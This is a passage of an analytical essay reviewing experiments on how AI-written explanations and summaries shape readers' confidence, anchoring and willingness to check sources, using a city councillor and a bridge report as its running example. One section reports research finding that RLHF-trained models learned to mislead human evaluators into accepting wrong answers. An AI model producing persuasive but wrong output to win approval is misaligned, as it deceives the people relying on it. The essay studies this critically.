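Here $N_r$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the person's confidence in right answer $i$ and wrong answer $j$. The name stands for "area under the curve". A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a reader gives two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers 80% and 50%. Of the four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in three, so the score is 0.75. If the reader becomes ten points more confident in all four answers, the score is still 0.75.

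People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the chatbots' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The barest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare ones, and most confident in those with long explanations. But length raised their confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

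Longer explanations contain more reasons, but these didn't help people spot the wrong answers, so they don't justify being more convinced. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to use the added reasons, though an engineer might well get more out of a long explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the chatbot 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of those questions.

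A longer summary has an advantage that a longer explanation of a trivia answer doesn't, because it has room for more of the source. A two-page summary of the bridge report will probably omit less than a five-line one, and the councillor would be right to trust it more for that reason. But she can't assume that a particular statement in it is more likely to be correct because details surround it.

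### Confident tone

Steyvers and colleagues also varied tone, by instructing the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Tone strongly affected readers, whose confidence fell with each step down. But the instruction also changed the content of the answers. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. Told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 gave that answer but invented a reason for doubt, adding that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

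Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Critical or Compliant?*, changing only individual words so that an explanation contained "might" and "perhaps", or "likely" and "suggests", or "definitely" and "it is evident that". Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's explanation. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations. They asked each person whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

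People reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, though their agreement and trust barely changed. They reported an error 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording.

However, these percentages seem to include explanations with no planted error. They average 46% across the three tones, close to the average for all explanations (48%) and well below the average for flawed ones (58%). Some of the drop may therefore come from people raising fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the researchers report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which were real errors that people should have caught.

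Omissions were also the hardest errors to notice, whatever the tone. People reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a planted contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of those with a missing step, and 15.5% of those with no error. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people whose explanation was sound. A missing step in an argument differs somewhat from a missing fact in a summary, since a reader may fill in an obvious step without noticing. But Park and colleagues showed people the picture and the description that the reasoning was about, so they had the material they needed to check it.

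If confident wording makes people less watchful, accurate hedging should help. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy as well as their trust. Steyvers and colleagues simulated accurate hedging by keeping only the ratings in which a model's tone happened to match its internal confidence. Readers' estimates were then closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, though. Participants who doubted an answer had no way to look up a better one.

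In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. Everyone saw the same text and could search the web or open links. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole response. A third saw a diagram that broke the response into steps and gave an uncertainty figure for each. The fourth saw red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty.

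None of the displays made people reliably more accurate. The shaded words made them agree with the model more often. The diagram made them check outside sources less, apparently because they consulted the uncertainty figures instead. Both the diagram and the bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the model more.

The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. Models are also often confident when they are wrong, so a wrong answer with little shading may look as if it has been verified. Still, one of the displays made people check less, and few other experiments in this area have recorded whether people checked anything.

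The way a model phrases its doubts may also affect how much people rely on its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect. But if a chatbot sounds sure of everything, readers can't use its tone to judge which answers to trust, just as they can't use ease of reading when all its prose is equally polished.

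### A fluent case for a wrong diagnosis

The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large medical experiment that compared written explanations with other ways of presenting the same AI verdict. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

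The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Everyone judged 12 photographs, with and without an AI's verdict. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Some people saw only the verdict and how confident the AI was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

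AI help raised overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how many percentage points people gained when the AI was right and lost when it was wrong.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Most of the effect in the last row, which has made the headlines, comes from the verdict. People did 14.6 points worse when they saw a wrong verdict with no explanation. Adding the written explanation increased that loss by 6.5 points, and increased the gain when the AI was right by 4.8 points. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues put the extra loss at 4.8 points, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

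Because the AI was right five times out of six, people with written explanations ended up improving the most overall, by 7.7 points against 4.8 with the verdict alone. Whether the explanation helps on balance depends on $a$, the share of cases the AI gets right. It breaks even with the bare verdict when the added gain equals the added loss:

$$4.8\,a = 6.5\,(1-a)$$

This gives $a \approx 0.58$, assuming the effects stay the same size as accuracy changes. Above 58% accuracy, the explanation helps more often than it hurts. Counting errors equally is a poor way to judge cancer advice, though, because missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles.

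Lay people trusted the written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that they found vague or generic ones more convincing. GPT-4V's explanations rarely invented a symptom. More often they applied a textbook criterion to an ambiguous feature, such as supporting a false diagnosis of melanoma by saying that one half of a mole didn't match the other. Many harmless moles are slightly lopsided, and a reader who looks for the asymmetry will find it. The photograph stayed on the screen, so these people hadn't skipped the source, but they looked at it with a plausible account in mind.

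The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph from a wide range of possibilities. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong AI advice made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which lets doctors test an explanation against what they already know.

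That may be so, but an accuracy of 11.5% can't fall by 21 points. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway scores no worse for following bad advice. Better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. But the researchers counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. If these were as hard as the rest, roughly seven in ten physicians would have been counted as deferential without looking at the AI at all. Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with the verdict alone, but the difference between the verdict alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant.

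The study also varied the order. Some people judged each photograph before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw the advice straight away and then reconsidered with it hidden. Accuracy at the second decision was about the same for both orders, among both lay people and physicians. Seeing the AI's advice first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, it increased the deferential share by 19 points, but the physicians were split across eight conditions with about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four people. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which is sensible, but this result is weak evidence for it.

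The experiment also does not show what made the written explanations persuasive, because they were readable, detailed and confident all at once. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

### Why training may favour convincing text

Chatbots may write persuasively partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards accuracy only as far as the people comparing answers can recognise it. When they can't, it rewards whatever makes an answer look right. The experiments above suggest that length and a confident tone both have this effect.

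Training on raters' choices may also discourage some errors less than others. Suppose a rater compares a sound but plain summary with a polished one that contains an error. She picks the plain summary if she notices the error, and the polished one seven times out of ten if she doesn't. If raters notice errors as often as the participants in *Critical or Compliant?* did, they would pick the polished summary 22% of the time when its error is a contradiction and 42% of the time when it is an omission. Both rates are below half, so training would still discourage both kinds of error, but it would discourage omissions much less.

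Wen and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared models before and after RLHF. The training did not make the models better at answering questions about long passages or solving programming problems, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some of the programs became harder to read, which suggests that training had rewarded any answer people would accept, whether or not it was polished.

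Later work has mostly described how models write without explaining why. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models hedge little because they favour helpfulness and decisiveness over admitting uncertainty. It also cites an earlier experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which models claimed 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Park and colleagues examined six models and found words of strong certainty in roughly 35% to 50% of responses and hedges in 24% to 48%, a modest lean towards confidence.

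We would expect all of this if human approval rewards confidence, but also if models simply imitate the encyclopedias and news articles they learned from, which don't hedge much either. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training on human feedback, as Wen and colleagues did. One such study can't show how large the effect is in today's commercial chatbots.

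### What readers remember

The qualities that make machine prose persuasive can also make it a good way to learn. Karell, Shu and colleagues tested what people remembered from accounts of two little-known events in *Generating the Past* (2025). One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when about 65,000 workers walked out. The other was a wave of student protests that began in 1968 and led American universities to create ethnic studies departments.

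In the first experiment, 193 people read about the strike, either in GPT-4o's summary or in a text adapted from a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. Those who read GPT-4o's summary answered more questions correctly, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.48. But GPT-4o had an obvious advantage, because the researchers had given it the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. They did this to make sure that both texts contained the same facts.

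The second experiment, with about 1,900 people, removed most of that advantage. GPT-4o wrote its summaries from a simple request, and the researchers compared them with Wikipedia articles edited to the same length. They chose questions that people could answer from any of the texts. The effect was 0.48 again. It held whether or not the researchers told people that a machine had written the text, and also for versions that GPT-4o wrote with a deliberate political slant.

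Karell and colleagues think the likely reason is that companies develop these models to summarise clearly and train them on what people prefer to read. GPT-4o's sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's, and its texts scored better on two standard measures of readability. So if easy prose makes the councillor too willing to believe the summary, it probably also helps her remember what it says about the corrosion. Remembering is useful only if the summary is accurate. The researchers tested people immediately after reading, on facts that every text stated correctly.

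A much larger set of experiments points the other way. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health from chatbots or ordinary web searches. The chatbot users learned faster but gained shallower knowledge and offered fewer concrete facts afterwards. The two findings are compatible. Karell's participants each read one text chosen for them, so the comparison was between two pieces of writing. People searching the web have to choose pages, compare them and work out what matters, and that effort probably helps them remember. The councillor's alternative to the summary is a sixty-page report, and reading it is closer to searching the web.

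Even an accurate summary can shift opinions slightly. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a companion study of the same two events. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave somewhat more liberal answers on related political questions than people who read Wikipedia, averaging 3.57 versus 3.47 on a five-point scale. Since the facts were correct in both texts, the difference presumably came from emphasis and tone, or from which facts each text included.

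The history experiments can't separate the effects of style and content, because machine and human texts differ in both. For this reason, some claims about fluency go well beyond the evidence. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) describe a "fluency trap" because people rated GPT-4's news items as more human-sounding than other models' items. They never measured how fluent the items were, and they acknowledge that testing the effect would require varying a text's features while holding its content constant.

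An experiment testing whether smooth prose affects how often readers check a summary against its source is still missing. Researchers would take one summary with a known omission, write it in smooth and clumsy versions that make exactly the same statements, put the source one click away, and count how many readers of each version click. Park's word substitutions come close to this, but they changed tone rather than ease of reading. Scharrer's translated jargon did change ease of reading, but the text wasn't machine-written.

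## How a summary read first affects the reading of its source

Anyone who opens the source after reading a summary already has an impression of what it says, and that impression may act as an anchor. Psychologists have studied anchoring mostly with numerical estimates, because shifts in them are easy to measure.

### The wheel of fortune

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

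Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to *insufficient adjustment*. In their view, people start at the anchor, decide it is wrong, and move away until they reach a number that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 25% if they started at 10 and at 45% if they started at 65.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later proposed *selective recall*. To decide whether the share is above or below 65%, a person first considers that it might be about 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit a high number, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes an estimate. Someone who started from 10% will have thought of facts that fit a low number, perhaps how many members are in Europe, Asia and the Americas.

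Trying harder should help if people adjust too little, but if they recall selectively, it may only bring up more facts of the same kind. They would then need to look for facts that point the other way. Both explanations could be true. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) review explanations of why early information often counts for more and note that several mechanisms may contribute to the effect.

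Most anchoring experiments present the anchor first, so they can't show whether the order matters. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which some people saw the anchor before the information they needed for their estimate, and others saw it afterwards. On average, estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came last. With an anchor of 18 tonnes and a true weight limit of 8 tonnes, those averages correspond to estimates of 12.9 and 11.2 tonnes. The paper reports an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, so I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

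### From numbers to prose

A summary, unlike a wheel of fortune, is evidence. The councillor *should* change her mind about the bridge when she reads two pages about it, so a summary's influence on people doesn't show that they are making a mistake.

The summary's influence would be a mistake if it persisted after she had read the whole report. Everything accurate in the summary came from the engineers' report, so a reader who had taken in all sixty pages could learn nothing more from the summary. She should reach the same view whether she read it first, last or not at all. In practice she will skip some of the report and forget some of what she reads, and the summary is then reasonable evidence about the pages she skipped. Outside the laboratory, this makes it hard to tell anchoring from sensible reliance.

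Selective recall also applies to prose more readily than insufficient adjustment does. Insufficient adjustment requires a quantity to adjust, so it could apply to an overall judgement, such as how urgently the bridge needs repair, but hardly to a story about what went wrong. For selective recall, an idea that the facts can fit is enough. If the summary opens with the new paint, the councillor may read the report as being about paint and remember the passages on paint best.

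### Misleading headlines above accurate articles

A headline is a very short summary that people read before the article. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that stressed a secondary point of the article instead of its main one. A summary that leads with a minor detail has the same fault. This fault is common in machine summaries. Alessa and colleagues found changed framing in about a quarter of those they tested.

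Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment. At the University of Western Australia, 51 undergraduates read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. In each story the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen substantially in the long term. Half the students saw a headline that gave the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and half saw the same article under a misleading headline, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". On a quiz immediately afterwards, students with the fitting headline scored 58% and students with the misleading one scored 46%.

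StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a *New Yorker* article on the research. According to the article, students who read the factual stories more easily remembered details that fitted the headline, but still drew sound inferences because the mismatch between headline and story was blatant enough for them to notice and correct. With opinion pieces, the headline had no effect on memory but made the students' inferences worse.

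If people were protected because they noticed the mismatch, a machine summary may be more dangerous when its slant is mild. Readers will probably notice a falling burglary rate under a headline about rising burglaries. They may not notice the slant when a summary mentions "some corrosion" and the report treats the corrosion as serious, because no particular passage in the report contradicts the summary.

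In a second experiment, 47 students read crime reports with a photograph of one person involved. The headline and opening paragraph were sometimes about someone else. When the headline and opening focused on the culprit, students rated photographs of victims and others on the side of justice more negatively. An opening can therefore affect a reader's impression of something it doesn't describe.

Ecker and colleagues suggest that a headline may steer readers towards one interpretation of what follows, and that readers may also struggle to update a first impression in memory once they learn that it was wrong. A simpler possible explanation is repetition. The misleading headline repeated the short-term rise reported in the story, so students read about the rise twice and the long-term fall once. An experiment that put the same headline at the end of the article would help to separate the effect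 of repetition from that of order.

*Cosmopolitan* once ran an article under the headline "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". For *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, researchers edited the article to describe accurately the modest increase in risk the original research had found. They then gave 629 American adults either the headline alone or the whole article. The headline was the original, a question or an accurate one. Afterwards, people answered three questions that tested whether they recognised facts from the article and three that tested whether they could apply them.

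People who read the whole article under the accurate headline got 0.73 more recognition questions right, out of three, than people who saw only that headline. Reading the article made no difference to the score when the headline was exaggerated. Among people who had the full text, both kinds of clickbait lowered recognition compared with the accurate headline, but not the ability to apply the facts, which matches what Ecker's students did with factual stories. The scores don't show whether people read the article and remembered it badly or skimmed it because they thought they knew what was in it, and only skimming would be a loss of scrutiny.

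### Evidence bent towards an early favourite

J. Edward Russo and colleagues have studied how a preference formed partway through a decision affects the way people judge later information. In their usual procedure, people compare two options, such as two restaurants, one attribute at a time. After each attribute, they rate which option it favours and say which is ahead so far. A comparison group rates the same attributes without having a favourite. People who already have a leader tend to rate new information as more favourable to it than the comparison group does, even when the information favours neither option.

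In a later experiment, Russo and two colleagues used this to lead people towards a poor choice. They used each person's earlier ratings to work out which of two options that person ought to like less, then began with the information that most favoured that option. This made people more likely to choose it, although they had enough information to avoid it.

This affects how the reader interprets evidence that is on the page, so it differs from selective recall, which depends on memory. Suppose that the engineers wrote on page 47, "Access to two bearings was restricted at the time of inspection." A councillor who believes that the bridge is basically sound may take this as a routine note about scheduling and miss the omission. One who expects trouble may see that nobody knows what state those bearings are in.

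Early information can push a reader's judgement of later information in either direction. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* presents a model in which one piece of information can either boost or discredit the next, and a large enough gap between them can produce a contrast. A councillor who has read that the bridge is in superb condition might find the chapter on corrosion more alarming as a result. When she forms her opinion may also matter. Bond and colleagues cite Hastie and Park, who argued in 1986 that judgements formed while reading tend to favour early information, whereas those formed later from memory tend to favour recent information.

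### A formula for changing one's mind

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model in 1992 that gives both results, depending on the conditions. In their *belief-adjustment model*, a person holds a current belief and shifts it by some fraction with each new piece of evidence. One version of the rule is:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - S_{k-1}\,]$$

Here $S_{k-1}$ is the belief before the new evidence, $S_k$ is the belief after it, $s(x_k)$ is the belief that the new evidence would support by itself, and $w_k$ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the person gives the new evidence.

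Suppose the councillor rates the condition of the bridge from 0 to 100. The summary is too favourable and leads her to a rating of 80. She then reads the report, in which every section supports a rating of 40, and each section moves her rating 30% of the way to 40. The first section takes her from 80 to 68, the second to 59.6 and the third to 53.7, which is still almost 14 points too high.

After $k$ sections her rating is $40 + 40 \times 0.7^k$, so she needs to read six sections to get within five points of 40. Her attention may also fade as she reads. If she gives the three sections weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, she ends at 60.2 instead of 53.7.

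The same arithmetic also gives an argument against reading the summary last. If she starts with the report, her impression is 40 after the first section and stays there. The summary then moves it 0.3 of the way to 80, which leaves her at 52 however much of the report she has read. Reading the summary last is therefore worse than reading it first if she reads four or more sections, and better if she reads fewer. This is because the latest item in this kind of running average always gets its full weight, while the effect of earlier items fades.

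Hogarth and Einhorn also described a *contrast effect*, which makes recent evidence count for even more when it conflicts with what came before. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, explain that the stronger a belief is, the more negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it. If belief runs from 0 to 1, and each piece of evidence scores from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), the simplest version is:

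$$S_k = \begin{cases} S_{k-1} + S_{k-1}\,s(x_k) & \text{if } s(x_k) \le 0 \\ S_{k-1} + (1 - S_{k-1})\,s(x_k) & \text{if } s(x_k) > 0 \end{cases}$$

A person who starts at 0.5 and meets evidence of 0.6 followed by −0.6 goes up to 0.8 and then down to 0.32. In the opposite order, the same evidence takes the person down to 0.2 and then up to 0.68. In both cases, the later piece of evidence has the larger effect. If both pieces point the same way, their order makes no difference, because the formula multiplies the same numbers in a different sequence.

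In the model, early evidence carries more weight mainly when people give a single judgement at the end of a short, simple series, because they anchor on the first item and adjust once for all the rest. It also carries more weight when people tire over a long series. The councillor's case doesn't fit either condition neatly. She gives one judgement, when she votes, but sixty pages of engineering are neither short nor simple, and she may or may not tire.

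Experiments with conflicting evidence have often found that the latest item has the most influence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this recency effect, which was larger when the conflicting items were further apart and persisted after training. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a study by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave the most recent outcome too much weight. Sarnoff, however, found that the order of the evidence affected only a quarter to a third of participants, who overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed.

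This is moderately good news for anyone who reads a misleading summary and then the source, because the source comes last and can outweigh the summary. But participants in these experiments usually can't miss a conflict in the evidence. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, for example, the evidence is coloured beads drawn from a hidden box, and the colour of each bead is obvious. The councillor, by contrast, has to recognise for herself that a paragraph about section loss in the girders is bad news.

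Russo's distortion would change the numbers that go into the formula. If the favorable summary leads her to read each section as supporting 50 instead of 40, her opinion falls from 80 to 71, 64.7 and then 60.3 over three sections. Reading more of the source corrects insufficient adjustment, but as long as she keeps misreading the sections by ten points, she will settle at 50 even if she finishes the report. If the misreading shrinks as her opinion of the bridge falls, the distortion will only slow her adjustment.

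### A summary at the top of the search results

The most direct test of whether AI summaries anchor people is a preregistered experiment with search results, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). The team, which is not the one behind the dermatology study, recruited 2,004 American adults. Each person saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral.

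Most people also saw a summary of about 100 words that GPT-4o had written from those results. The researchers had told it to stress only the benefits or only the harms, so every summary left out one side of the argument, though the results on the same page included both. The summary appeared at the top of the page for some people and in the middle for others, and about 400 people saw none. Everyone then rated the product or practice on six-point scales and reported what they intended to do and which policies they supported.

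People who saw a summary moved towards the side it took. The table gives the share of variation in each measure explained by the summary's presence or its position, after setting other factors aside.

| Measure | Summary or none | Top or middle |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Intentions | 1.8% | 0.2% (not significant) |
| Policy support | 1.7% | 0.1% (not significant) |

A summary of benefits raised people's attitudes by 0.38 points on average (Cohen's *d* = 0.25), and a summary of harms lowered them by 0.40 (*d* = 0.27). Intentions and policy support shifted reliably only after summaries of harms.

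Position mattered much less, which anchoring does not easily explain. If people had moved because they read the summary *first*, putting it in the middle should have removed most of the effect. However, the percentages in the table exaggerate the contrast because the measure squares differences, so an effect half as large appears as a quarter. In points on the scale, a summary in the middle of the page shifted attitudes by roughly 0.29 and one at the top by roughly 0.49. The estimated effects of position on attitudes were 0.10 and 0.17, but the experiment was only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.2, so it could easily have missed a small effect on intentions.

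Putting the summary in the middle of the page also doesn't guarantee that people read the results above it first. A block of text labelled as an AI overview stands out among links, so some people may have gone straight to it. Eye tracking would show the order in which they looked at the page.

Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in the time people spent on pages with and without a summary. They take this as a sign that everyone paid a similar amount of attention. But the pages with a summary had about 100 more words. If people read the summary and still finished in about the same time, they presumably spent less time on the results below it. That would be a small loss of scrutiny, though the researchers didn't measure which parts of the page people read.

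People who said they knew less about the topic, and people who trusted AI more, shifted their attitudes and intentions further towards summaries of benefits. The result for people who knew less fits the councillor's position, but participants rated their familiarity only after seeing the page, when a clear summary might already have made them feel better informed.

No group in the experiment saw a balanced summary, so it can't separate the effect of having a summary from the effect of having a one-sided one. The links on the page also didn't work. The researchers say they have since run a study with clickable results, which could show whether people who see a summary open fewer of them.

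### Before, during or after

A first impression can also help. The clickbait study attributes the influence of headlines to the *advance organiser* effect, in which something read beforehand gives the reader a structure to fit later information into. That structure is a bad one when the headline is misleading, but an accurate preview should make the source easier to understand correctly.

In *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Profeti and Pinzauti gave 36 people short explanatory articles. Some also got AI-written summaries before, alongside or after the article, as either a connected paragraph or bullet points. The summaries helped people recognise correct answers on multiple-choice questions, most of all when the summary came first, but did not help them recall the articles without prompts.

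The timing of the summary mainly affected how well people learned what was in the summary. That is a good reason to read a faithful summary first, but it doesn't suggest that doing so helps anyone find details the summary leaves out, such as the bearings on page 47.

People who saw bullet points were more likely than people who saw a connected paragraph to accept false answers that the researchers had planted as lures, with an odds ratio of 5.93. If readers of the paragraph accepted a lure 10% of the time, readers of the bullets would accept one about 40% of the time. Profeti and Pinzauti think that fragments make it harder to keep track of where information came from. Bullet points leave out the words that connect one fact to the next, and readers who imagine those connections may later remember them as part of the article.

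These estimates are rough because the study had only 36 people, some of whom saw no summary, so I wouldn't redesign a product based on the odds ratio. The study does show that reading order isn't the only thing that matters, since the format of a summary can affect what people wrongly believe they have read. The summaries accompanied short articles, though, which people are much more likely to finish than an engineering report.

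### Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first

If first impressions distort judgement, doctors should do worse when they see an AI's opinion before forming their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The AI gave its own diagnoses instead of summarising a record, but the doctors had the whole case in front of them, as a careful reader of a summary would have the source.

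The 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis and decided whether to revise. Two doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

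Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The difference of about three points between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most directly, doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. The dermatology study found about the same accuracy in either order.

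The doctors may still have been anchored. The AI alone scored 87%, well above the doctors' score without it, so a doctor strongly influenced by it would have done well. The trial included no cases with deliberately wrong advice to test how much the same influence would lower doctors' scores.

The orders differed in more than timing, because the AI was also susceptible to anchoring. When it received the doctor's answers along with the case, its list tended to agree with them, even though it had been instructed to set them aside. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. A second opinion is worth less when it is formed with knowledge of the first, so part of the advantage of hearing from the AI first may be that its opinion was then independent.

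Showing the AI's analysis second could also do harm. After reading it, doctors improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12, about 8% of the total. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, and it had only enough participants to detect a difference of about ten points or more between the orders.

### When a pull towards the machine does harm

A simple model shows why the AI's accuracy decides the result. Let $a$ be how often the AI is right, $h$ how often the person would be right alone, and $r$ the share of cases in which the person goes along with the AI regardless of whether it is right. The person's accuracy is then:

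$$A = r\,a + (1-r)\,h$$

Raising $r$ helps when $a$ is greater than $h$ and hurts when $a$ is smaller. If we treat the scores in the diagnosis trial as if they were accuracies, $h$ is 75% and $a$ is 87%. The doctors scored 82% when the AI gave a second opinion, which corresponds to following it in about 58% of cases, and 85% when it gave the first opinion, which corresponds to about 83%. On this reading, seeing the AI's opinion first made the doctors defer to it much more often, and this improved their scores.

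If the AI had been right only 60% of the time and had influenced the doctors just as much, those who saw it second would have scored about 66%, and those who saw it first about 63%. Both groups would have done better without it. The same influence that raised scores by three points in the trial would have lowered them by nearly four.

The model underestimates how well people do when they can recognise bad advice, because their $r$ is lower when the AI is wrong. It also treats every error as equally serious. But it explains how one experiment can find that seeing a machine's answer first is harmless and another can find that it is dangerous, even if people behave the same way in both. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who edits a note drafted by an AI.

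A summary's average accuracy can be misleading. A summary may be right in 95% of its statements, and the councillor would do well to accept most of them, since she is not an engineer. But when she opens the report, the accuracy that matters is the summary's accuracy on the points that could change her vote. The summary omits the uninspected bearings, so a strong first impression from it can only make the note about them on page 47 look less important than it is.

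One doctor in the trial, who had seen the AI's opinion first, did check it against the source. The AI had stated that the patient had a fever, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When the doctor pointed out that the case described no fever, the AI agreed at once.

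## Why readers stop at the summary

Anchoring can distort how the councillor reads the engineers' report only if she opens it. She may instead finish the two-page summary, feel that she knows enough, and turn to the next agenda item. Stopping there could be a mistake or a sensible use of her time, depending on how likely the summary is to mislead her and how much harm an error would do.

### Good enough

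Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence of people doing this in complicated situations. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and look for a satisfactory option. He called the dividing line the *aspiration level*. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000 and accept the first offer above that, although a later buyer might have paid $25,000. Simon named this behaviour *satisficing* a year later.

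Satisficing saves a lot of effort. Simon estimated that a chess player who looks eight moves ahead for each side faces about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he looked only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he examined fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two games he tested. Satisficers also don't need to estimate how much effort it would take to get more information, because they stop searching when they find something satisfactory.

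The house seller can see at once whether an offer is above $15,000, but the councillor can only judge whether a summary *looks* good enough. She might check whether it answers her questions and is coherent, but a summary that leaves out the uninspected bearings can pass both checks.

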